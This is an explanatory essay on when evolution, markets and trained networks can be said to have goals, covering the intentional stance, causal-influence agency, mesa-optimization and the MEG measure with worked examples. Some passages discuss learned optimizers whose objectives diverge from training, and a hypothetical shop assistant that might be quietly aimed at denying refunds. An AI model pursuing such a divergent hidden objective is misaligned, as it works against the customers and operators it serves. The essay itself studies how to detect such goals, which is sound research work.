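# When does a process have a goal? Evolution, markets and trained networks

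## What it means for a process to have a goal

A process is goal-directed when its activity aims at some outcome, as a walk to the shop aims at buying milk. Philosophers study this, along with the related ideas of function and purpose, under the name teleology, from the Greek *telos* ("end" or "goal"). Almost nobody disputes that people have goals, but there is much less agreement about whether anything else does, and by what standard. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby counts snake plants, thermostats and even the water cycle among the arguable cases. Natural selection, markets and the training of neural networks (computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers) are harder to judge than any of these. All three produce highly ordered outcomes, and people routinely describe them as wanting things.

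Natural selection consists only of some organisms leaving more offspring than others and passing on the traits that made the difference. It involves no foresight. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) reports that biologists usually take Darwinism to rule out a goal for the evolutionary process but to leave room for goals in the organisms that evolve. People say that selection "wants" genes to spread, but it is unclear what has that want, because an organism such as a swallow flying south has no notion of genes either.

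People sometimes say that the market "wants" capital to flow to its best use. Investors want a return, and a firm may set its price to maximise profit, an example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). None of them needs to care whether capital goes to its best use. If the market has that goal, every participant could lack it.

A network trained with reward may not have reward as its goal. Reward is a number that a training procedure computes from the network's actions and uses to adjust the network. In the usual set-up, the number is never given to the network as an input and no longer needs to be computed after training. For reasons like these, Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake, because reward shapes the computations inside the network and those computations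 may be about something else, such as picking up trash. Language models complicate the picture because they may have been trained on a lot of text about reward, but a model could learn about reward without pursuing it.

### Some terms

An *optimizer* is a process that reliably moves some measurable quantity in one direction, whether or not anything in it represents that quantity. Even a marble in a bowl qualifies, because it reliably loses height until it settles at the bottom. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose work Okasha discusses, wanted a theory of goals that would exclude the marble. A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at. This definition doesn't say what makes behaviour directed at an outcome, because that is in dispute.

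A *function* is what a trait or part is for. The heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart does not have a goal. Okasha makes the same point about a stag's antlers. We can sensibly ask what they are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers do not act as a foraging animal does.

A *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes, such as "move towards the smell of cheese". A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse in a small grid, with a utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The researcher assigns these numbers, and the mouse may or may not have anything like them in its head.

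*Fitness* is roughly an organism's expected number of surviving offspring. An *equilibrium price* is one at which buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell. When the price is higher, unsold goods tend to push it down, and when it is lower, shortages tend to push it up.

*Gradient descent* trains a network by reducing its loss, a score of how badly it performs. For each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, the procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times. In reinforcement learning, the adjustments make actions that led to high reward more likely. When the adjustments stop, the policy that training has produced no longer changes and is called a *frozen policy*.

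### The chess program and its queen

A digital thermostat stores a number, say 20, compares it with the reading from its sensor, and switches the boiler on if the reading is lower. The stored number is an *explicit representation* of a goal, meaning a distinct internal state that stands for the goal and that the system uses to choose what to do. According to Okasha, some but not all animal behaviour works by the same kind of comparison. A *tacit goal* describes how the whole system behaves but isn't stored anywhere inside it.

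The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The designer of a chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who believed it could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But although the rival program represented many things, none of them amounted to the thought "I should get my queen out early".

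Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, found that several quite different machines would fit the anecdote, or nearly fit it. He set one aside as boring. Its code might not mention getting the queen out early, but the machine might still construct that goal while running, because it has a rule for bringing out its highest-rated piece in circumstances that happen to arise early. The goal would then be explicit in the running machine, though not in the code.

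The more interesting machines never construct a representation of the goal. Suppose a chess program considers its less valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if none of them has an acceptable move. Suppose also that its designer tuned the scoring of moves for the later parts of the game, where aggression is worth a lot. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the lesser pieces all score badly and the program keeps moving its queen much too early, even though the order seems to guard against this. Cummins calls such information control-implicit, meaning that it lies in the order in which the program does things.

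The tendency can also depend partly on things outside the machine. Suppose a chess program has rather weak tactics for seizing the centre of the board, none of which mention queens. Good opponents will respond to them in similar ways, and in the resulting positions only the queen can protect the knights, so the program brings it out early. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that rely on counting turnings and spotting a parked car. They lead to one particular house, but nobody could work out which one without a map or the street itself. He calls this kind domain-implicit, and observes that getting the queen out early is then really the opponent's goal.

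Finally, the program might contain a plain instruction to move the queen early, which the machine executes without representing it. This differs from Dennett's story as written, but Cummins thinks the distinction between executing an instruction and representing it matters. A rubber band follows the rule "if pulled, stretch" without representing the rule. Similarly, the machine cannot use its instruction as a premise in reasoning or drop it in light of evidence. On Cummins's view, the machine therefore does not share the programmer's belief that the queen should come out early.

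Against the usual opponents, "it thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts the behavior of all these machines about equally well. Against a beginner who never makes the standard replies, the machine with the weak tactics may well leave its queen on its starting square, while the machine with the instruction brings it out regardless. Changing a routine that contains no reference to queens would stop the machine with the badly tuned scoring from bringing its queen out early.

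El-Gaby and colleagues found a signal in the brains of mice for how far the animal had progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) cite this work in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that the mice need no explicit representation of the goal to reach it. Failing to find a stored goal inside a system is therefore weak evidence that it has no goal.

### Three accounts of having a goal

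If a system can have a goal that isn't written down, something else must make it true that the system has that goal. There are three main proposals for what that is, and none requires the goal to be explicitly represented.

On the predictive account, a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal predicts what it does. The idea comes from Dennett's *intentional stance*. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the procedure. We treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, work out what it ought to desire, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. For example, we might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook. *Precis of the intentional stance* (Dennett, 1988) counts any system that this strategy predicts well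 as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". MacDermott and colleagues have since turned the idea into a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In the causal-influence account, Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They also state this definition formally using causal models. The profit-seeking firm in their example would probably charge a different price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as any plug, but stopping the water is not its goal, because the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

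The third proposal identifies a behaviour's goal from the history that explains why the behaviour exists. When a donkey curls back its top lip as if laughing, it exposes an organ that senses pheromones. Tugby explains that this helps donkeys to survive, and so helps explain why they have lips and organs of that type. Philosophers call such an effect a *selected-effect function*, meaning a past effect of a trait that explains why the trait was kept. The historical account of goals extends the idea from parts to behaviour, so that behaviour is directed at whatever effect led selection, or training, to preserve it. Theories of selected function differ over the details.

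### Why the choice of account matters

In many cases nobody has to choose between these accounts. Okasha remarks that if a bird dances to attract mates, it makes almost no difference whether we call attracting mates the function of the dance or its goal. The accounts give different answers when the situation is new, which is often when people most want to know what a system's goal is.

Freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of the day. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps, whereas its function is to provide a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology, noting that light is the main cue but that the advantage that explains the behaviour is probably avoiding predators. If steady light is the goal, plankton in a tank with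 a bright lamp above it and hungry fish at the bottom should sink towards the fish. Someone who thought the goal was to avoid predators would predict that the plankton stay up, and would probably be wrong.

That mistake is easy to make, but accepting the historical account doesn't require it. The history supports different claims, that the sinking is failing at what it is for and that selection might alter it if the tank lasted for enough generations. To apply the causal-influence account, an experimenter would rig the lamps so that sinking brings more light instead of less, give the animals time to find this out, and see whether they begin to rise. If they go on sinking, their policy does not depend on the effect of sinking, and by this standard the individual animal does not have steady light as its goal, however well that goal predicted its movements in the lake.

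Frozen policies raise the same difficulty for trained networks. Suppose a policy steering a simulated mouse through a grid was rewarded during training when the mouse reached cheese, and the mouse now reaches it every time. Training stops, and someone then swaps the controls so that the command "left" moves the mouse to the right. Unless the frozen policy already includes some way of responding to its own failures, the mouse will smell cheese to the left, issue the command "left", and move away from the cheese for as long as the simulation runs. "It is after the cheese" fitted every run before the swap, but if that means the mouse is a rational agent pursuing cheese, we would expect it to blunder a few times and then correct itself.

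Kenton and colleagues therefore hold that a learnt policy is generally not an agent by itself, but that the system that includes the training process is one, because retraining in the altered grid would produce a different policy. On the historical account, the frozen policy is still connected to cheese, because reaching cheese is why training left the weights as they are. This connection gives some reason to expect the mouse to recover if the same training resumes with the controls swapped, but no reason to expect it to recover before then.

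## Deciding which system and which timescale to judge

Two people can agree about everything the mouse with the swapped controls will do and still disagree about whether it is trying to reach the cheese. One is judging the frozen policy alone, the other the policy together with the training process that could correct it. Many disputes about goals are like this, so it helps to agree on what we are judging before asking whether it has a goal.

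### The rewired heater

Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls to 18 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a similar failure. If the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the thermostat keeps running the heater, because it doesn't predict what the heater will do or learn from what happens.

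Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat and its designers together are. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made a thermostat that turns the heater on when the room is too warm, so the larger system would have adapted.

Whether a thermostat adapts depends on what we mean by "adapt". *Feedback is central to agency* contrasts a car that follows a fixed list of turns with one that uses sensors to get around other vehicles. The thermostat is more like the second car, since it reacts to the temperature all day. But the rewired heater requires a new rule, and the thermostat can only keep applying the old one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no neutral way to choose between these two senses. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in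 its output counts, but not if it has to respond differently to the same input.

The same reasoning applies to a spinal reflex. When someone touches a hot pan, a nerve pathway through the spinal cord pulls the hand away before the person decides to move. If pulling away made the burn worse, the reflex would still fire. If our ancestors had evolved in a world where pulling away always made burns worse, we would presumably have a different reflex. So the system that adapts is the reflex together with the evolutionary process. A person is an intermediate case and can learn, within a lifetime, to hold on to a hot plate to avoid dropping the food.

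These systems also adapt at very different speeds. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who puts on a coat when cold with a species that may take many generations to grow warmer fur. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts by making changes that last for different lengths of time.

An experiment that is too short can miss an agent. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse that can revise its decision rule only between runs through a grid. The mouse can't respond if the experimenter changes the effect of its movements for a single run, but it can learn about a change that applies to every run. Its failure to adapt during one run would therefore show very little about whether it is trying to reach the cheese.

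### When training stops

On one view, a frozen policy can still be an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, discusses DQN, a program that learnt to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Its training took account of what each move made possible later, so it could learn to pass up points now to reach a position where more were available. Butlin argues that an output is an action if it results from learning of this kind. DQN's moves still result from that learning after its engineers stop the training, so on this view the frozen program is still an agent.

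Butlin accepts that a network trained to copy DQN would not be an agent, even if it played just as DQN does. Suppose engineers train the copy by showing it many screens along with the move DQN made on each. This training corrects the copy whenever its move differs from DQN's, but takes no account of what the move leads to.

Butlin could agree with Kenton and colleagues about how frozen DQN would behave. If someone reversed the joystick, both could expect it to play badly until it had more training. If the copy were perfect, it would make the same moves as DQN in every future game, so calling only one of them an agent could not help anyone predict those moves. The label might still help explain them. DQN passes up early points because doing so led to higher scores during its own training, whereas the copy does so because DQN did. Real copies are imperfect, so knowing how a network was trained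 may give some clue to what it will do on an unfamiliar screen.

### Inherited goals

Kenton and colleagues write that simple agents "often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them". This could mean that a thermostat has its own goal, which it got from its designers roughly as children get a language from their parents. Or it could mean that the goal belongs to the designers and the thermostat is only a tool for achieving it.

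What counts as a mistake by a device can depend on what the device was chosen to do. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes an American vending machine with a device that accepts US quarters. Panama once minted quarter-balboas from the same stock, and the device cannot distinguish the two coins. In the United States, the device makes a mistake when it accepts a balboa. But if the owner of a soft-drink franchise in Panama chooses the device because it accepts balboas, then accepting a balboa is correct and accepting a quarter is the mistake.

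The device's inherited purpose determines what counts as success, and a business decision in Panama can replace that purpose while nothing inside the device changes. Measuring how the device responds to weight and size is a better way to find out which coins it would accept than looking at its purpose.

A system's goal may still be its own even if it came from elsewhere. Dennett also imagines a person who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a giant robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, and it may have to bargain with other robots, one of which might persuade it to give up its mission. If an artefact's purposes always belong to its maker, this robot has none of its own. But on the picture that Dennett borrows from Richard Dawkins, natural selection shaped humans as machines for preserving our genes. Anyone who denies that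 the robot has purposes of its own must therefore explain what humans have that it lacks.

The philosopher Fred Dretske answered that the robot's internal states could acquire meanings of their own once it had learnt from its surroundings, but could not have them at the moment of its creation. Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when an organism is learning what a state means and the period when it can be wrong. A frozen policy has such a line, because engineers choose when to stop training. But they may have stopped only because the budget ran out, and it is hard to see why that should settle what the network's states mean.

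The thermostat and the robot both got their purposes from a maker. If their equipment were rewired, the thermostat would carry on as before, while the robot could notice the problem and look for another way to protect its passenger. So on the causal-influence account, a system can have a goal it inherited, but inheriting the goal isn't enough. Inheritance matters more on the historical account, because there a behaviour's goal depends on its past.

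Some cases fall in between. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for food. Dennett thinks the reason for this behaviour is clear, but that we still have to find out how far the reason is the chick's own. One test would be to feed a chick less each time it pushes an egg out. If it kept doing so anyway, that would suggest that the reason explains why cuckoos evolved the behaviour but doesn't guide this chick.

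### Searching and steering

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes two kinds of process. Designing a thermostat is selection, because the designers can consider many designs before they build one. The thermostat's own operation is control. It never compares alternatives, and it has only one room, so each time it switches the heater on or off, it changes the temperature it has to respond to next.

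A typical selection process generates a candidate, tests it, and tries again. Only the candidate it finally selects matters, so bad ones along the way waste little except time. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which gets only one flight. Each turn affects where it can go next, and it cannot go back and try another route.

This makes control harder to measure than search. We can compare the result of a search with a candidate picked at random from the same set, but to say how well a missile steers, we have to decide what other paths it might have taken and what an unguided missile would have done.

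Search and control are often combined. Training a network to control a robot is a search that produces a controller. A chess program is also a controller, since it plays each game only once and every move affects the result, but it chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced terms for a search that produces another search. They use "optimizer" more narrowly than this report does, for a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer in this sense, because its designer did the searching. The training algorithm is the *base optimizer*. If the network it produces also searches in this way, the network is a *mesa-optimizer*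 ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

The two optimizers can have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Training might produce a network that looks for doors or one that looks for red things, and both would do equally well in those mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the two networks would go to different places. The training objective cannot correct the second network, because it no longer affects the network's actions once training is over.

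Demski objects that this definition leaves out some very effective systems. A guided missile that tracks its target and uses a formula to work out how to turn has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it never searches through alternatives. They also say that plants are not trying to achieve anything and merely follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, whereas Demski sees plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. A trained network that doesn't search could likewise steer towards a bad outcome without planning to. Hubinger and colleagues left open whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective, and whether search is enough.

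Demski is not certain that selection and control are different kinds of thing. They may be two ways of analysing the same thing, as when we study a chess program's search and then ask how well it plays against people. Natural selection is also hard to classify, because it tries out many variants, as a search does, but the variants have to survive while it is going on. Even so, the distinction guards against the common mistake of treating training's search for high-reward policies as direct evidence that the resulting policy searches for anything.

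### Adapting without changing the weights

A language model can adapt during a conversation even though its weights stay the same. It produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the conversation so far, including its own earlier text and any results from other software. If one of the model's attempts fails, the record of that failure can affect what it does next.

Suppose a language model is steering the mouse with the swapped controls and can see a record of each command and its result. After the mouse moves away from the cheese once or twice, a capable model will work out what is wrong and switch to the opposite command. If someone then opens a new conversation without that record, the model will make the same mistake again. Many systems avoid this by saving notes and adding them to later conversations, so a note about the controls could keep the mouse on course for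 months.

Whether this policy is frozen depends on how we describe it. The weights define a fixed rule that takes the whole record and returns the next piece of text. But the rule for what to do when there is cheese to the left changed after a couple of failures. The model is as fixed as a thermostat over a single command, but it can correct itself over a conversation.

Butlin argues that a language model trained only to predict the next word of existing text is not an agent, because its outputs never affected its later inputs during that training. On Butlin's account, such a model would not be an agent even if it corrected for the swapped controls, whereas a frozen DQN that cannot correct itself would be. The causal-influence account would tend to imply the opposite in both cases, if we judge the language model over a whole conversation. Developers often train language models further by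 reinforcement learning, which could make them agents on Butlin's account too.

### Setting up the question

Abel and colleagues conclude that any judgement about agency is relative to a frame, a set of prior choices such as where the system ends and which changes count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system. But a train's speed also depends on what we measure it against, and once we have chosen the track, the speed isn't up to us. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but what someone needs to know will often favour one frame. For example, a person in a cold house needs to know what this thermostat will do tonight, not whether its designers would have built a different one.

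Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refund requests, and the shop's owner wonders whether the model is trying to avoid paying refunds. The owner could investigate this after making four choices.

1. **Name the system.** "The assistant" could mean the network alone, or the network together with its instructions and the software that lets it issue refunds.
2. **Draw its boundary.** Decide whether saved notes are part of the system, and whether the staff who revise the instructions are. If the staff are included, the system may respond to complaints that the network never sees.
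3. **Say how long it has to change.** A single conversation leaves time to react to one customer. A month leaves time for notes to build up, and a year may include retraining.
4. **Name the variable it might be aimed at.** Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that we know how to measure and how to change. The amount paid in refunds is one, and the length of conversations is another. The two may be easy to confuse if refusing a refund is also the quickest way to end a conversation.

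The owner might settle on whether the network and its saved notes, over one month, act so as to keep refund payments low.

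## Testing whether a goal predicts the behaviour

On the predictive account, the shop's owner can test the assistant by assuming it wants to keep refund payments low. The owner works out how a sensible agent with that goal would handle each request, then compares these predictions with the month's records. Such an agent would presumably refuse doubtful claims, offer vouchers, and pay in full mainly when a refusal would lead to a more expensive dispute. If the assistant pays most doubtful claims without argument, the goal predicts its behaviour badly.

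The guesses also depend on what the assistant knows. In *True Believers*, Dennett proposes assuming that a system believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. If the notes record forty customers who successfully contested a refusal, the owner should assume that the assistant expects more successful challenges. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a mistake in the notes. Dennett also starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard as circumstances require.

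A prediction can be useful without picking out a single action. Dennett points out that a typical chess position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can rule out the rest without knowing anything about its program.

### A goal for every behaviour

Dennett saw that this test might be too easy to pass. He said that the lectern in his lecture room could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicted that the lectern would stay put, but everyone already knew that, and Dennett had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit.

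The same trick works with utility functions. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other sequence, the creature maximises its utility perfectly. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Rohin Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function isn't enough to make behaviour goal-directed. The trick depends on what the utility function is defined over. Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to whole histories of actions.

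The hypothesis that a system is completely indifferent fits any behaviour, because if every outcome has the same utility, whatever the system does is optimal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that this hypothesis avoids false predictions only because it makes no informative ones.

There are two standard ways to rule out goals that fit too well. The first is to penalise complicated goals. The twitching creature's utility function has to list every twitch, whereas "get the cheese" is short. The second is to let goals mention only the results of a system's actions, not the actions themselves. Neither rules out indifference, which is simple and mentions no actions, but we can rule it out by giving credit only for predictions that beat chance.

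### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A "device" description states which output follows each input, while an "agent" description states a goal, and we work out the outputs by asking what would achieve it.

Each of the many possible devices and goals has a description that assigns some probability to the behaviour we observed. A weighted average over the devices gives one probability for "device", and a weighted average over the goals gives one for "agent". In the most general version, each extra bit in a description's length halves its weight. If we began by thinking "device" and "agent" equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the final odds equal the ratio of the two averages.

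Orseau and colleagues tried a simple version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion rules. The agents had just four possible goals, one for each balloon, and sometimes took a wrong step.

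The table gives a score for each description, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the path. Scores are in *nats*, and a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
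| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A gap of 6.85 nats, as for the magenta balloon, means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds for an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1. This is because the route, though inefficient, was even harder to explain as a series of reactions.

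Orseau and colleagues argue that the wall-following triangle need not want to avoid walls, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains its behaviour without any goal. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the experiment shows only that this rule predicts better than a desire for balloons. The method gives the random path a 92% probability of being a device, but it has no option for "neither", and guessing every move at random would have predicted the path better than both descriptions, with a loss of only 138.6 nats.

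In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. If agents could never change their goal, the agent description took 92.1 nats and the device description took 64.5, so the device description was better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent description of the same path took only 30.3 nats, which made it much better than the device description.

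This approach explains why a thermostat is a borderline case. The mechanical description, "if it is colder than the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the temperature near the setting". By contrast, the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance toward a system even if it only reacts.

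However, a device description can also include planning, since "Work out which move is best for winning and make it" is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. If only length counts, adding a planning program lengthens a device description by a fixed amount, so it need never be longer than the agent description by more than that. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising the time a description takes to run, because the planning program may be short but slow. Nearly everything might then look like an agent, since planning isn't counted against agent descriptions, so they propose a heavier penalty on the length of goals to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends so much on these choices.

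### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues took the second approach, using chance instead of a device as the baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the best prediction based on a goal does than random guessing.

In the earlier example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, with a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. To test whether the goal predicts this behaviour, we need to predict how a mouse of limited competence would pursue cheese. If we predicted that it would do the best thing every time, we would give its mistakes a probability of zero, and a single mistake would refute the hypothesis that it is pursuing cheese.

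MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. At each level they choose the policy with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most random one. This policy is as good at getting cheese as the level requires and has no other regularities. Together, these policies form the *maximum entropy policy set*, which we can call Q. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then:

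MEG(π, U) = max over q in Q of E[ Σ ( ln q(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here q(a | s) is the probability that the predicting policy q assigns to action a in situation s, and n is the number of available actions. The sum Σ covers all the decisions in a run. E is an average over the situations and actions that π produces, and "max" means we use whichever member of Q predicts best.

For the mouse, the calculation goes as follows.

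1. **Find the mouse's expected utility.** It is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.
2. **Write down the policies in Q.** Each goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), where the number β measures how reliably it pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection.
3. **Find the best β.** The policy in Q that also earns 0.6 goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. This requires e^(2β) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
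4. **Score its predictions.** On average, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. **Score random guessing.** With two options, this is ln 0.5 = −0.69.
6. **Subtract.** The result is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

A perfect mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score on a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

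MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence. Suppose we had to choose between "it goes for the cheese 80% of the time" and "it moves at random". Twenty typical runs of the first mouse would favour the 80% hypothesis by about 47 to 1. Twenty runs of the perfect mouse would favour "it always goes for the cheese" over random movement by about a million to one.

For longer tasks, a computer can find β by trial and error. It starts with a guess and works backwards from the last step, calculating how valuable each action is to a pursuer with that β, allowing for the pursuer's later mistakes, to get a predicted policy. The computer raises β if the real policy earns more utility than the predicted one, and lowers it if the real policy earns less. It stops when the two utilities match, then compares the predictions with chance.

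If the goal is unknown, the computer can adjust the utility function at the same time to find the one that predicts the behaviour best. This search may miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

### Chasing the cheese and fleeing it

Doubling all the utilities should not change the score, since +2 and −2 describe the same preference for cheese as +1 and −1. If β were fixed at 1, however, doubling them would raise the predicted probability that the mouse goes to the cheese from 0.88 to 0.98, making a perfect mouse appear more goal-directed. MEG avoids this because the best β halves when the utilities double. Adding the same amount to every utility has no effect either.

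Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the utility function that rewards getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this as a measure of how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. The shop's owner should use this version, because otherwise an assistant that gives away as much money as possible could get the same score as one that gives away as little as possible.

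*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a different measure, the intention quotient, which scores how well a policy achieves something, from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best. The mouse that usually approaches the cheese would get 0.8, and the one that usually flees would get 0.2. A high quotient is weak evidence of intention when the best and worst policies achieve nearly the same result, so a separate check is needed that the system's actions make much difference.

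### Goals out of reach

MEG includes a version of that check. If a system's actions cannot affect anything in the utility function, every policy earns the same utility. The most random policy at that level of utility is random guessing, so the score is zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard question whether this is the right answer. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. No strategy there is better than any other at getting cheese, so a test based only on whether behaviour is optimal would count every mouse as goal-directed towards cheese, even one that wanders at random. They accept that MEG gives zero here, but argue that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid. In their view, the score shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

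Both mice score zero, which means that the cheese hypothesis predicts their behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score does not distinguish a mouse with no interest in cheese from a ravenous one that has no chance to show it. Telling them apart would require testing them with cheese present. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not evidence that a system lacks it.

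In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the zero-score result applies or not depending on how we model the situation, since the mouse's choices lead to different places along the way. But even if the model included those places, the score would be zero as long as the utility depended only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, because every policy would earn the same utility, as in the empty grid. If the utility also depended on how long the mouse survived, its choices could matter and the score could be positive, but we would then be testing for a different goal.

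### Means and ends

A mouse might want cheese for its own sake, or only to be full an hour later. MEG has trouble telling these apart, which follows from a theorem about what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. If the mouse's actions affect its later fullness only by affecting whether it gets the cheese, then its highest MEG score for any goal about cheese is at least as high as its highest score for any goal about fullness.

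The proof converts one goal into the other. We take any utility function over fullness and give each cheese outcome the average utility that follows from it. If cheese leads to fullness nine times in ten, the utility of getting cheese is nine tenths of the utility of being full plus one tenth of the utility of being hungry. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so they predict the same behaviour.

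This helps when checking a system for long-term plans, because a system steering towards something next week must also be steering towards something tomorrow. But a high score for the nearer outcome does not show that the system pursues it for its own sake. The theorem also requires that the system affect the later outcome only through the nearer one. The assistant's replies may affect the shop's profits by annoying customers as well as through refunds, so an assistant strongly directed at profit may not look strongly directed at low refunds.

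### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them, and on 30% of moves the wind blows the agent one extra square up. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal square, −10 for a cliff square, and −1 for any other square.

The first experiment used policies that usually made the best move but sometimes made a random one. As the rate of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, the score for the real reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20. A small neural network also searched for the utility function over the squares that best predicted the behaviour, and the score from that search fell from 26.1 to 2.9. When the rate of random moves was 90%, both scores were close to zero.

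The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, since the first policy was pursuing the reward nine times out of ten. The likely reason is that MEG models imperfect pursuers as often making minor mistakes but rarely disastrous ones, whereas the test policies were as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. No value of β fits that pattern well, but an invented utility function can fit it better. Orseau and colleagues' method might have identified the real goal more easily, because the imperfect agents in their experiment make mistakes in much the same way as the CliffWorld policies.

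The second experiment used policies that made no mistakes and made the task easier by adding goal squares. The score for the real reward was 37.8 with one goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, because more policies would succeed. The scores from the open search stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching only those predicted its route better than the real reward did. With one goal square, the search's highest score was only 34.3, below the score for the real reward, so it had probably missed the best available goal.

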